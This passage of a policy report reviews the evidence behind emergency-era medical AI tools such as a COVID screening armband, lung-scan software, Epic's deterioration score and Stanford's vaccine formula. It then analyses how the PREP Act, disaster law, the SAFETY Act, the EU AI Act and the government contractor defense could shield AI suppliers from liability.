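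Most of the studies checked whether a tool's output matched a reference, such as a laboratory test. Only one examined deaths, comparing mortality before and after a tool was introduced. That comparison is weak evidence in a pandemic, because treatments and the mix of patients also change from month to month.

The tools that monitored patients for deterioration had some of the weakest evidence, although doctors may use them to decide who needs intensive care. Six of the nine had FDA clearance or authorization and six had no public evaluation, so at least three had FDA permission but no public evaluation that a hospital could check.

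The review relied on public documents in English, so it probably missed some tools and some unpublished tests. Mann and colleagues concluded that nobody could tell how much the tools had benefited patients overall. Some of them could still have helped a great deal.

### An armband that screened for infection

On March 19, 2021, the FDA authorized the Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor, the first machine-learning device it had allowed for screening people for signs of COVID-19. The device is an armband worn above the left elbow for three to five minutes. According to Tiger Tech Solutions' *Package Insert / Instructions for Use*, two light sensors record the pulse of blood through the upper arm. A small processor picks out features of this signal and feeds them into a model trained to recognize patterns such as those of blood that clots too easily. The FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update* describes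 such clotting as a common abnormality in COVID-19 patients.

The armband shows a red light if it detects the pattern, green if it does not, and blue if the reading is inconclusive. Trained staff could use it only on people over age five who had no symptoms and had just passed a temperature check. They were to treat a red light like a fever, which could mean sending the person for a test or into quarantine. The armband could not diagnose COVID-19, because sepsis, cancer and severe allergic reactions can also turn the light red.

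FDA's *Fact Sheet for Users* (2021) gives the results of the main study, which enrolled 467 people without symptoms in a hospital setting:

| | Red light | Green light |
|---|---|---|
| Infected, according to a laboratory test | 68 | 1 |
| Not infected | 22 | 376 |

The armband agreed with the laboratory test for 98.6 percent of infected people and 94.5 percent of uninfected people. About three-quarters of its red lights were correct in the study, where 15 percent of people had the virus. That share would be lower in most crowds, where far fewer people are infected.

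Suppose a stadium, one of the settings the FDA suggested, used the armband on 10,000 people, of whom 1 percent were infected. The armband would flag about 99 of the 100 infected people and about 547 of the 9,900 others (5.5 percent), so roughly 85 percent of its red lights would be false alarms. The readings would take at least 500 hours of armband time.

In a second study, in schools, the armband made no mistakes among 419 people, seven of whom were infected. At the hospital study's error rate, it would have produced about 23 false alarms. It did better most likely because fewer people in schools have the other illnesses that can trigger a red light. A study of that size could still miss a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.7 percent. At that rate, the stadium would have up to 72 false alarms alongside its 99 correct ones. The share of false alarms depends heavily on who wears the armband.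 Seven infected people are too few to show how often it misses an infection.

A false alarm from the armband usually leads to a test and perhaps some time in quarantine, and people with a green light still had to follow the usual precautions. The FDA's "may be effective" standard seems reasonable for a device with such limited consequences. The same evidence would be much harder to accept for a tool that sends patients home from an emergency department.

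### Software that reads lung scans

For imaging software, the FDA instead announced on April 23, 2020, that companies could change products it had already cleared without applying for a new review, as long as the changes did not create an undue risk. Mezher (2020) reported in *FDA eases rules for imaging systems, fetal and maternal monitoring devices* that the policy would last only as long as the public health emergency. Companies had to judge the risk themselves, although the FDA recommended ways to validate and label the changes.

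According to AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, the policy let companies add features that measured the lungs, pointed out hazy patches associated with COVID-19, or tracked a patient's condition over time. Companies could not claim that the software could diagnose or triage COVID-19 on its own, distinguish it from other lung diseases, or predict how a patient would fare. The FDA thus waived review mainly for software that helped doctors look at scans, and kept it for software whose conclusions might replace the doctor's.

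American hospitals do not seem to have rushed to use AI tools. Mann and colleagues found only two lung-scan tools in use in the United States, compared with nine in China. They also found one new product that reached patients without review under blanket FDA guidance, a tool that used X-rays to check the position of a breathing tube.

Japanese regulators reviewed and approved three AI tools for detecting COVID-19 pneumonia on CT scans within two months of each application, according to *Systematic analysis of the test design and performance of AI/ML-based medical devices* (Yuba and Iwasaki, 2022). The companies tested the software alone, using between 190 and 704 existing cases, and did not have to show that doctors made better decisions with it.

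The three tools had an average specificity of 54.7 percent, meaning that they correctly cleared just over half of the people who did not have COVID-19 pneumonia. InferRead CT Pneumonia cleared about 91 percent of them, while Ali-M3 and a Fujifilm product each cleared only 37 percent. The American triage devices in the same study, which look for other urgent conditions such as bleeding in the brain, had an average specificity of about 92 percent.

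If doctors used Ali-M3 on 200 patients, 20 of whom had the disease, it would flag about 18 of the 20, along with about 113 of the 180 patients without the disease. A list of 131 suspects would be little help to a hospital short of isolation rooms. The tool might still help rule out the disease, since it would clear 69 people and be wrong about only two of them. Laboratory tests were scarce and slow in mid-2020, so even a crude filter may have had some value. However, the approval tests could not show whether doctors used it sensibly.

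In the United States, some officials and companies later tried to make exemptions from review permanent. As he left office in January 2021, health secretary Alex Azar proposed to end advance review for dozens of types of device. Health Imaging's *Radiology advocates urge HHS to reject ‘extraordinarily concerning’ proposal weakening AI oversight* reports that the plan covered seven low-risk types, for which the FDA had waived review during the pandemic, and possibly 83 moderate-risk types, including AI that helps radiologists detect disease. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Imaging Associations Express Concern About AI Proposal*, three radiology associations instead called for tests at several hospitals and continued monitoring.

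A software company, Harrison.ai, asked for a similar exemption in October 2025, and the FDA refused on April 1, 2026. According to Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, the agency looked at every product it had cleared over several years in one category of radiology software. Reviewers had put all of the applications on hold at some point, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies had already won clearance for a similar product. The FDA also rejected the argument that radiologists would notice mistakes, because they often cannot tell whether the software was right until a biopsy or later illness shows it.

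This is unusually direct evidence of what is lost by waiving review. The companies chose to submit these products and expected them to pass, yet reviewers found problems with the testing every time. But the FDA was defending its own role, and a hold may concern paperwork as well as serious errors, so the finding does not show how many patients an exemption would have harmed.

### A warning score that hospitals tested later

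Some hospitals relied on a tool they already had, the Epic Deterioration Index. This score is built into Epic Systems' electronic health record software and estimates which patients on ordinary wards will soon die or need intensive care. It updates every 15 minutes, and at least 100 US hospital systems use it, according to *Augmenting existing deterioration indices with chest radiographs to predict clinical deterioration*.

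Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, searched for outside tests of Epic's tools published since 2018. The earliest they found for this score appeared in 2021, a year into the pandemic. One of them followed 392 COVID-19 patients at the University of Michigan, about 103 of whom deteriorated. If doctors had treated a score of 69 or more as an alarm, about three-quarters of the alarms would have been correct, but the score would have caught only 39 percent of the patients who got worse, missing about 63. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but produced more false alarms.

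The Michigan researchers also measured how often the score ranked a patient who deteriorated above one who did not. It did so 79 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. In a study of 500 COVID-19 patients elsewhere, the figure was only 63 percent. Across all seven studies of the score, in which most patients did not have COVID-19, it was 79 percent, almost exactly what Epic had reported.

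Epic's sepsis warning did much worse. The company had reported 76 to 83 percent, but outside tests found 65 percent. A hospital that trusted Epic's numbers in 2020 would have been right about one tool and wrong about the other, and could not have known which without testing them on its own patients.

*Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized Adults* (Byrd, Southwell and colleagues, 2023), an analysis of more than five million predictions for 13,737 patients, later raised further doubts about the deterioration score. Individual predictions were acceptable, but the score did poorly at identifying which patients would deteriorate at some point during their stay. It was also less accurate for patients who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native.

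These tests needed only hospital records, not experiments on patients. A hospital could run a new score for a few weeks without displaying it, compare its warnings with what happened, and then decide whether to show it to nurses. This would take time in an emergency, but much less than a clinical trial.

### Stanford's vaccine formula

In December 2020, Stanford Medicine used a formula to decide which staff would get its first 5,000 doses of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine. The formula chose seven of Stanford's roughly 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors in training, although many of them treated COVID-19 patients. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine passes over front-line residents, fellows in initial vaccine allocation* (2020) reports that some senior doctors who were working from home were given priority over them.

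Stanford's formula followed rules that people had written, PBS explained, and did not use machine learning. Talking Points Memo reports that the residents lost out because they were young and had no assigned location for the formula to use. Neither factor sounds unreasonable alone, since older people faced greater danger from the virus and some departments had more infected patients than others. But residents rotate between departments, so a formula that relied on a fixed workplace could overlook people who worked in several risky ones.

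On December 18, at least 100 residents and fellows protested at the hospital. Tim Morrison, who ran its ambulatory care team, told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work", according to BigDATAwire (2020). Stanford apologized the same day, New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) reported. Within a week, Stanford had replaced the formula with one that gave more weight to contact with COVID-19 patients, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020).

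Time pressure is a poor excuse for this mistake, because anyone who counted the residents on the list before Stanford announced it would have seen the problem in minutes. The mistake was corrected quickly because the people who lost out worked together, understood what had happened and could compare their results. Patients whom a triage tool wrongly rates as low risk usually don't know other patients' scores, and may not know that a tool was used. Many errors in medical AI would therefore stay hidden unless hospitals looked for them.

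### Outcome testing in 2026

The emergency only partly explains the shortage of outcome trials during the pandemic, because regulators rarely require such trials for medical AI in normal times. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered clinical trial, and 12 to a peer-reviewed publication. Three devices had trials whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology had 1,059 of the devices but only three registered trials.

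The true numbers are probably higher, because Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in the FDA's summaries and would have missed many that began after clearance. They also acknowledge that the FDA monitors devices in ways the public cannot see. But the Radiological Society of North America also said in early 2026 that there were relatively few trials of AI devices that follow patients forward in time.

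Most of the trials they found measured accuracy or another indirect measure of health. Such measures can be informative. Yuba and Iwasaki describe a randomized trial of GI Genius, software that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy. Doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8 percent of patients with the software and 40.4 percent without it. When doctors find more of these growths, fewer of their patients tend to die of bowel cancer, so the result suggests a benefit to health. Accuracy is less closely linked to health for a triage or deterioration score, because an accurate warning helps only if a nurse notices it and the hospital has a bed and a treatment to offer.

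Problems also appear after clearance. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 950 AI devices that linked 6 percent of them to recalls, nearly half of which came within a year of clearance.

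## Which AI systems could existing emergency law protect in a pandemic, disaster or cyberattack?

Existing American emergency law could protect some AI systems, although Congress wrote it for other products. The PREP Act probably covers medical software that the FDA has cleared or authorized, as long as a declaration covers the disease. Disaster laws usually protect the public agency that issues an evacuation warning but not the company that sold it the software. The SAFETY Act of 2002 can cap a cybersecurity company's damages after an attack, but only if the homeland security secretary determines that the attack was an act of terrorism. The European Union lets authorities skip some checks on AI in an emergency, but the developer remains liable.

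The table shows whether existing American emergency law could protect each system. The medical rows assume that the health secretary has issued a declaration for the disease.

| AI system | Developer | Organization that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical software with FDA clearance or an emergency authorization | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| Medical software sold only under enforcement discretion | Probably not protected | Probably not protected, except by some state laws |
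| Formula that allocates scarce vaccine | Unclear | Probably protected |
| Software that helps design a vaccine | Probably protected | Probably protected |
| General chatbot that answers medical questions | Not protected | Unclear, if a health department runs it |
| Evacuation warning system | Not protected if sold; possibly protected if donated | Usually protected, if it is a public agency |
| Cyber defense tool with SAFETY Act approval | Unclear, because protection depends on the secretary | Unclear, for the same reason |
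| Cyber defense tool without approval | Protected only for monitoring and sharing information | Protected only for monitoring and sharing information |

### Medical software in a pandemic

To qualify for immunity under the PREP Act, software must be a medical device and have one of the kinds of FDA permission that the Act requires. Software is generally a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, however, Congress excluded several kinds, including software for hospital administration and some software that gives doctors a recommendation and the reasons for it, so that they can check it. A tool that explains its recommendations may therefore not qualify for immunity, even though an opaque tool can qualify once the FDA clears it.

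Existing emergency law most easily protects cleared or authorized software. The COVID-19 declaration covers "any diagnostic, any other device" used against the disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 2* (2025). Immunity probably applied when staff used the Tiger Tech armband as its FDA emergency authorization allowed. The Act covers losses from a product's administration to, or use by, an individual. A nurse who runs triage software is an individual using it, so the Act arguably applies even though nobody gives the score to a patient. The Act also protects laboratory tests that patients never handle. A plaintiff could still object, and no appeals court seems to have decided the point for software.

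The Act covers a product only when staff use it against the declared disease, so immunity would vary between patients on the same ward. If a deterioration score missed a COVID-19 patient's decline, the family could not sue for negligence, but the family of a man with a broken hip in the next bed could sue over the same error.

Software sold only under enforcement discretion lacks the FDA permission that the Act requires. The health department's general counsel offered hospitals a possible way around this in April 2020, in its first advisory opinion on the Act, which would extend immunity to products that a person "reasonably could have believed" were covered. A hospital that mistakenly thought its triage tool had clearance could rely on that opinion. But the opinion does not bind courts, and its legal basis is weak because *§ 247d–6d* of the U.S. Code applies the "reasonably could have believed"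 test only to whether the patient belonged to the population and area in the declaration. A hospital that knew the tool had no clearance could not use the argument.

It is less clear whether emergency law would protect lung-scan software that companies changed under the FDA's April 2020 policy. The FDA had cleared the original product but had not reviewed the new features. If a new feature that highlighted hazy patches misled a doctor, the company would argue that the FDA had cleared the product, and the patient's lawyers would answer that it had cleared a different version. Both arguments are plausible, and the question would come up again because AI companies often change their products.

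Crowell & Moring's *PREP Act Immunity from Liability for COVID-19 Related Medical Equipment* advises that the Act's protection for suppliers covers makers of ventilator components. The Act should therefore protect a company whose software adjusts the airflow in an authorized ventilator.

### Allocating and designing vaccines

An algorithm that allocates vaccines is probably not a device, because it does administrative work. It may still be protected because the vaccine it allocates is a covered countermeasure. If one of the Stanford medical residents whom the hospital's formula passed over in December 2020 had caught COVID-19 and sued, Stanford would have argued that it was a program planner, a category that the general counsel's fourth opinion extends to private businesses.

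The COVID-19 declaration can also protect decisions to withhold a product, which would help Stanford answer the resident's argument that the Act covers losses from using a vaccine and she never received one. The fifth opinion treats a deliberate choice about who gets scarce supplies as part of program planning, but it does not extend immunity to a facility that simply neglected to buy any. Stanford had made a deliberate choice, even though its formula worked badly.

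According to the sixth opinion, a program planner such as the hospital can have immunity even if it does not follow the federal vaccine committee's recommendations on who should be vaccinated first. Judges don't have to follow any of these opinions, and courts have split over claims about products that nobody used. Stanford would probably have won, but a resident who asked only for a court order to change the formula might have avoided the immunity because the suit would not seek damages.

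A company that supplied the formula is less certain to be protected. A contractor that designed the formula with the hospital could reasonably claim to be a program planner too, because it gave the program technical advice. A company that had sold the hospital general scheduling software a year earlier would have a much weaker claim.

Developers of AI that helps invent a vaccine have a clearer route to immunity, because the PREP Act treats suppliers of research tools as manufacturers. A related section of the U.S. Code defines "research tool" to include computer software developed to assist in the discovery of products such as vaccines. That definition does not formally apply to the PREP Act, but a court would probably find it persuasive. If a model proposed the protein for a vaccine that later injured people, its developer would probably have the same immunity as the vaccine company. A general-purpose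 model that researchers used might not fit the definition, because its developer did not build it to help discover such products.

### A chatbot that gives medical advice

Suppose that during a pandemic a man with chest pain asks a general chatbot whether he should go to the hospital. The chatbot tells him to rest, and he dies at home. The PREP Act would not protect the developer. A general chatbot usually has no FDA clearance or authorization, and the man used no other covered product. The developer is not a licensed health professional and was not running a vaccination or treatment program.

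The answer could change if a state health department used the same chatbot to advise residents on whether to take an authorized antiviral drug. The department would be a program planner, and the developer could argue that it supplied the program with scientific advice. If the chatbot recommended a dangerous dose, the injury would come from a covered drug, much as it did in *Waters v. Kory*. The developer would have a reasonable argument for immunity, but no court appears to have considered a similar one. The argument would fail for unrelated advice, such as how to treat a broken ankle.

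### Evacuation warnings

Disaster law, by contrast, mainly protects governments and the people who act for them. Suppose a county uses an AI system that reads river gauges, rainfall forecasts and camera images and sends evacuation warnings to residents' phones. One night the system rates a rising creek as safe, so no warning goes out, and several people drown.

The county would probably have immunity. California's Emergency Services Act, for example, protects the state and its local governments from claims over performing or failing to perform a "discretionary function" in an emergency. This is a decision that involves judgment or policy, such as how much rain should trigger a warning. The federal Stafford Act gives federal agencies similar protection for their disaster work. Courts are less willing to excuse a failure to carry out a fixed duty, so the families would have a better case if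 the county's rules required an official to check the system every hour and nobody did.

An older case suggests how courts might treat a faulty forecast. In November 1980, a storm killed lobster fishermen off the coast of Massachusetts. The National Weather Service had not predicted its strength, and a wind sensor on one of the government's weather buoys was broken. A trial judge held the government liable, but an appeals court reversed the decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986), reasoning that how to run a forecasting service was a matter of policy. A county could use the same reasoning to defend its choice of an AI system and the sensors that feed it. It is less clear what a court would do if no official made a decision on the night of a disaster, though the county would argue that it used its judgment in choosing to automate the warnings.

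The same immunity would usually protect the county if the system raised a false alarm. In January 2025, Los Angeles County sent an evacuation warning meant for people near one wildfire to phones across the county, which has almost ten million residents. Officials blamed a fault in a private company's alerting software.

Most of these laws do not protect the developer. California's immunity for discretionary functions covers only public bodies, so the drowned residents' families could sue the developer for negligence, or for a product defect if the court treated software as a product. A 2006 federal law bars subscribers' claims against wireless carriers over sending or failing to send an emergency alert. It would help a carrier that failed to deliver a warning, but would do little for a developer whose system never issued one.

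Donating the system could change the result in some states. A Texas law protects people and companies that give assistance or advice on managing a disaster at a public agency's request, unless they act recklessly or expect payment beyond their expenses. A developer that lent its system to a Texas county for free during a flood could probably use this law, but one that sold the county an annual subscription could not. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 is narrower because it covers only individuals. It would protect an unpaid volunteer who passed on the system's wrong advice, unless the volunteer was grossly negligent, but it would not protect the volunteer's organization or the developer.

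### The SAFETY Act and cyberattacks

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, and on December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October. Defenders may want AI tools that can respond without waiting for a person. Suppose a hospital lets such a tool disconnect any computer that looks infected. During an attack, it mistakes a group of bedside monitors for infected computers and disconnects them, and a patient dies.

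The main federal shield for a case like this is the *Support Anti-terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies Act of 2002* (2002), known as the SAFETY Act, which the U.S. Congress passed after the September 11, 2001 attacks. It offers protection to sellers of technology that can prevent terrorist attacks or limit the damage from them. The Department of Homeland Security lists software among the eligible products.

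A seller must apply to the department before an attack. Officials consider factors including evidence that the technology works, the size of the seller's possible liability, and whether the seller would probably withhold the technology without protection. Approved technology receives a "designation", typically for five years. Technology that needs more testing can receive a temporary designation. This lasts up to three years and may cover only certain sites, according to Patterson Belknap's *A Shield From Cyber Liability*. The department has complained that a growing number of applicants send too little information for it to judge whether their technology works.

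The department sets how much liability insurance a designated seller must carry, but it cannot require more than private insurers will sell at a price that leaves the product affordable. The required amount is also the limit on the seller's total liability for an attack. If the department required $25 million of insurance and the injured people proved losses of $300 million, they would share $25 million, or about eight cents on the dollar. The Act also bars punitive damages and reduces awards by whatever victims receive from other sources, such as their own insurance.

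Some sellers can obtain a higher level of approval called certification. The seller must supply safety and hazard analyses, and the department reviews the design and decides whether the technology performs as intended and is safe to use. A certified seller can then use the government contractor defense, which shields suppliers of government-approved products and can defeat a product liability claim entirely. Courts must presume that the defense applies unless the seller committed fraud or willful misconduct when submitting information to the department.

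The SAFETY Act also protects customers, because victims can sue only the seller and not an airport or other customer that used the technology (Ramish, Bolinger and Dickinson, 2026, *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*). The hospital in the invented case would have this protection if its defense tool had been approved and the Act applied to the attack.

The Act covers only claims arising from an "act of terrorism", and the homeland security secretary decides what counts. To qualify, an act must be unlawful, cause harm in the United States (or to certain American ships and aircraft), and use methods intended to cause mass destruction, injury "or other loss". The definition does not mention political motives. The National Law Review's *Homeland Cybersecurity Limiting Cyber Liability Through Anti-Terrorism Statute* reports that the department interprets harm to include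 financial harm, so a ransomware attack could qualify. Finch (2015) told a House subcommittee that the secretary had broad discretion over which unlawful acts could trigger the protection.

No secretary appears to have used that discretion, even after attacks on crowds. According to LexBlog, the government did not declare the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing an act of terrorism under the Act. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas music festival in 2017, the hotel company MGM filed more than a dozen lawsuits against victims, asking courts to rule that the Act shielded it. The department made no determination. MGM agreed to pay $800 million to settle, and no court decided whether the Act applied.

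In 2018, industry groups tried to remove this uncertainty for cyberattacks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed a Senate bill that would have made protection depend on the effects of a cyber incident rather than on who caused it. Its coalition called the department's way of invoking the Act "opaque" and worried that officials could deny protection by never deciding. Congress did not pass the bill. In 2021 it gave the secretary a separate power to declare a "significant incident" in cyberspace, for up to 120 days at a time, which helps federal agencies coordinate their response but does not protect companies from lawsuits.

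AI cyber defense tools can probably qualify for SAFETY Act approval. The Department of Homeland Security has already approved cybersecurity products from companies such as Honeywell and Alert Logic, as well as the internal security program of Southern Company, an electric utility. Keeping the approval might be harder. According to the department, a seller can lose its protection if it makes significant changes to the technology without reporting them. That condition is easier to meet for a baggage scanner than for an AI tool whose developer may replace the underlying model several times a year.

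The developer of the hospital's tool would need to get approval before the attack and keep its notices of major changes up to date, and the secretary would need to determine that the attack was terrorism. Even then, the Act would protect the developer only from claims that arose from the attack. If the tool disconnected the monitors when there was no attack, ordinary law would apply.

### Sharing information about cyber threats

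A second law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, covers a narrower set of activities and does not require a declaration. It bars lawsuits against companies for monitoring computer systems for threats and for sharing technical information about attacks, as long as they follow its rules, such as removing personal information they know is unrelated to the threat. It also protects companies from antitrust claims for sharing this information with each other. The law would cover the use of an AI tool that scans the hospital's network and warns other hospitals about a new attack.

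The law would not protect the decision to disconnect the monitors. It authorizes companies to operate "defensive measures" on their own systems, but its bar on lawsuits covers only monitoring and sharing information. Michael Daniel, who leads a group of companies that share threat data, told Roll Call (*Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026) that the existing definitions could cover much of what is needed for AI, but he would add new ones for threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model by training another on its answers.

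Congress let the protection lapse on September 30, 2025, and restored it on November 12. It lapsed again on January 30, 2026, and returned four days later. A stopgap funding bill then moved the next expiry to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul has blocked a long extension, demanding that Congress also restrict government pressure on social media companies.

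Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that 35 business groups asked Congress in November to renew the law for ten years. The groups argued that AI shortens the time defenders have between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, and that companies will share information quickly only if they are sure of their legal position. The House version of the annual defense bill includes the ten-year renewal, but the Senate version does not.

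The lapses offer a small test of that argument. Daniel said he had not seen "too much change" in information sharing without a long-term renewal, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from joining. This is one person's impression, and his members already had sharing arrangements and could expect Congress to restore the law. It suggests that a short gap in protection does little to stop companies that already share information, but it is weaker evidence about companies that have yet to start.

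### The European Union's approach

Article 46 of the EU's AI Act allows an emergency exception similar to an emergency use authorization. Developers of "high-risk" AI, which includes systems for prioritizing emergency calls, must normally complete a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before putting a system into use. For exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health, a national authority can temporarily allow use before the assessment is complete, but the developer must still finish it.

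In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to people's lives, police and civil protection agencies can start using a system immediately and request permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they have to stop and discard the results, but discarding them cannot reverse an evacuation that the system has already prompted. Medical devices and other products with their own EU safety laws follow the emergency exceptions in those laws instead.

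Article 46 will matter little until the high-risk rules take effect, because until then there is no mandatory assessment for an authority to postpone. The rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states backed new dates of December 2, 2027, for systems such as those that prioritize emergency calls, and August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that other safety laws regulate.

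The exception grants no immunity. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will also soon make AI developers easier to sue. It applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving negligence. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

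As in Britain, developers can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, although member states may remove this defense in some cases. The defense would be weak for the triage tool in the hypothetical pandemic case, because its developer could have discovered the problem by testing the tool on patients with the new disease once hospitals had treated enough of them.

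The directive also prevents member states from limiting a developer's liability to injured people. A European government that wanted to protect an AI supplier in a pandemic could not bar claims over defects, as the PREP Act does, but it could indemnify the supplier, as governments did for vaccine makers.

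## What protects AI suppliers from lawsuits in wartime?

American military suppliers have several protections from lawsuits, none of which requires a public health declaration. Courts can reject claims over a design that the government approved. The government can agree to cover losses from unusually dangerous risks, and companies that obey compulsory orders have a defense in court. These protections suit helicopters better than AI models because nobody specifies a model's behavior in detail. In April 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a broader wartime immunity that some appeals courts had given contractors. Foreign civilians gain little from that ruling and usually bear their own losses.

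A hypothetical case shows how the rules work. The US Army buys an AI model that picks out enemy vehicles in drone video. The contract requires it to find at least 95 percent of the enemy vehicles in the Army's test footage and to mislabel no more than 2 percent of other vehicles as enemy. The model passes. During a war overseas, after the first snowfall, it labels an American truck and a village bus as enemy vehicles, and a commander orders strikes on both. The truck's driver loses a leg, and several bus passengers die.

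### Suits against the government

The driver cannot sue the Army. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States when its employees are negligent, but in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court held that the Act does not cover injuries in the course of military service. The driver would receive medical care and disability benefits without proving fault, but would not receive damages.

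The passengers' families cannot use the Act either. It excludes claims that arise in a foreign country and wartime claims "arising out of the combatant activities" of the armed forces. That leaves the model's supplier as the most obvious defendant for both the driver and the families.

### The government contractor defense

A supplier's main protection comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia during a training exercise. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, arguing among other things that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outward, against the water pressure. A jury awarded him $725,000.

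The Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal law can block injury claims against manufacturers of military equipment, even though Congress had never passed a statute to that effect. Officers who choose the equipment have to trade safety against combat effectiveness, and nobody can sue the government over that choice. If injured people could sue the manufacturer over it instead, the manufacturer would raise its prices and taxpayers would still pay.

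The government contractor defense applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment conformed to them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. It covers training accidents as well as combat, and it can defeat a civilian's claim as well as a soldier's. The SAFETY Act extends it to certified anti-terrorism products.

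Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be just a "rubber stamp" from an official who never noticed the defect. The manufacturer would then escape liability for a mistake any competent engineer would have caught.

### Can the government specify a learned system?

The Army's contract for the targeting model sets accuracy targets but leaves the supplier to decide how to meet them. The Court described a similar case, a government order for an air conditioner that specifies the cooling capacity but not the construction. The manufacturer could meet that order and still add a safety feature that state law required, so the defense would generally not apply. In their commentary *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, Koesters and Lemons, two lawyers at Baker Donelson, expect the same difficulty with AI because AI specifications tend to describe what a system should do rather than how it should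 work.

The Army's approval of one fixed version of the model seems to give the supplier only a weak defense for errors that nobody anticipated. The supplier could argue that the model's billions of numerical settings describe it more exactly than any blueprint describes a helicopter. But the Court required precise specifications to make sure that a government officer had considered the feature in dispute. No officer considered how the model would treat snow-covered trucks, and no engineer chose that behavior either, since the model learned it from its training footage.

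The defense is much stronger for choices that officers actually made. Suppose they told the supplier to make the model more sensitive, knowing that it would miss fewer tanks but mislabel more trucks as tanks. The Court wanted to protect that kind of trade-off, so the supplier could probably defeat a claim that the setting was reckless.

Contractors have lost the government contractor defense before because the government's instructions were vague. After Hurricane Katrina, people whose property had flooded sued Washington Group International, an engineering firm, over its work for the Army Corps of Engineers in New Orleans. In 2010 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit go ahead because the specifications for the disputed work were not reasonably precise.

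Ordinary commercial software has even less protection. The Court said that if an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no significant interest in which way their hatches open. If an Army logistics office bought the same route-planning model that retailers use, and the model sent a fuel convoy over a bridge too weak to hold it, the supplier would probably have no contractor defense. The Army would have bought the product as it was.

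It is also hard to settle whether an AI model conforms to its specifications. Koesters and Lemons call conformity "probabilistic rather than binary". If the targeting model examined 10,000 harmless vehicles, it could mislabel 200 of them and still meet the 2 percent limit, so the strike on the truck does not by itself show a breach, which helps the supplier. But under the contract, accuracy was measured on the Army's test footage, and the driver's lawyers would argue that the Army wanted a model that also worked in winter. An update after the test would further weaken the supplier's position, since the Army would have approved a different version.

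The duty to warn covers only dangers the supplier actually knew about. A supplier whose engineers had seen the model fail in snow and kept quiet would lose the defense, but one that had never tested it in snow would have had nothing to report. The Court deliberately avoided a stricter rule that would have exposed contractors who helped with a design to liability unless they identified every defect. Its rule removes the incentive to hide a known danger but gives suppliers no reason to look for unknown ones. The Army could require winter tests in the contract to make suppliers look.

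Koesters and Lemons add that an AI supplier usually understands how its system fails better than the military does. A court would therefore want to see the supplier's internal test results. A general notice that the model can make mistakes might not count as a warning about snow, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

### Combat contractors after *Hencely v. Fluor*

*Boyle* concerned a product, but many contractors provide services in war zones, such as running bases, repairing vehicles or, increasingly, maintaining software. Some appeals courts protected these contractors by extending the combatant activities exception, whose text covers only the government. Under these courts' rule, people could not sue a contractor over work that was part of combat activities under military command, even if the contractor had disobeyed the military's instructions.

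The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026. The case arose from a suicide bombing in November 2016 at Bagram Airfield, an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber was Ahmad Nayeb, a Taliban operative, and the explosion killed five people and wounded 17. Nayeb worked in a vehicle yard for a subcontractor of Fluor, which helped run the base. The military required contractors to hire as many Afghans as possible, and it had approved Nayeb although it knew about his past involvement with the Taliban. Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, confronted Nayeb before Nayeb could reach a crowd at a Veterans Day race, and suffered a fractured skull and brain injuries.

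The Army's investigation put most of the blame on Fluor. Fluor's staff were supposed to escort Nayeb whenever he left his work site, but he walked around the base for nearly an hour before the attack. They had also lent him tools unrelated to his work, which he used to build the bomb. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law.

Six of the nine justices let the suit continue. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that Fluor's contract resembled the one for the air conditioner in *Boyle*, because Fluor could have obeyed both the military and state law. Federal law protects a contractor that did what the government told it to, but the government had neither ordered nor authorized Fluor's lax supervision.

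The Court also rejected the government's proposal to protect contractors whenever a claim arose from both combat activities and work within the scope of their contracts. It noted that Congress can expressly protect contractors when it wants to, as it has for those that test atomic weapons.

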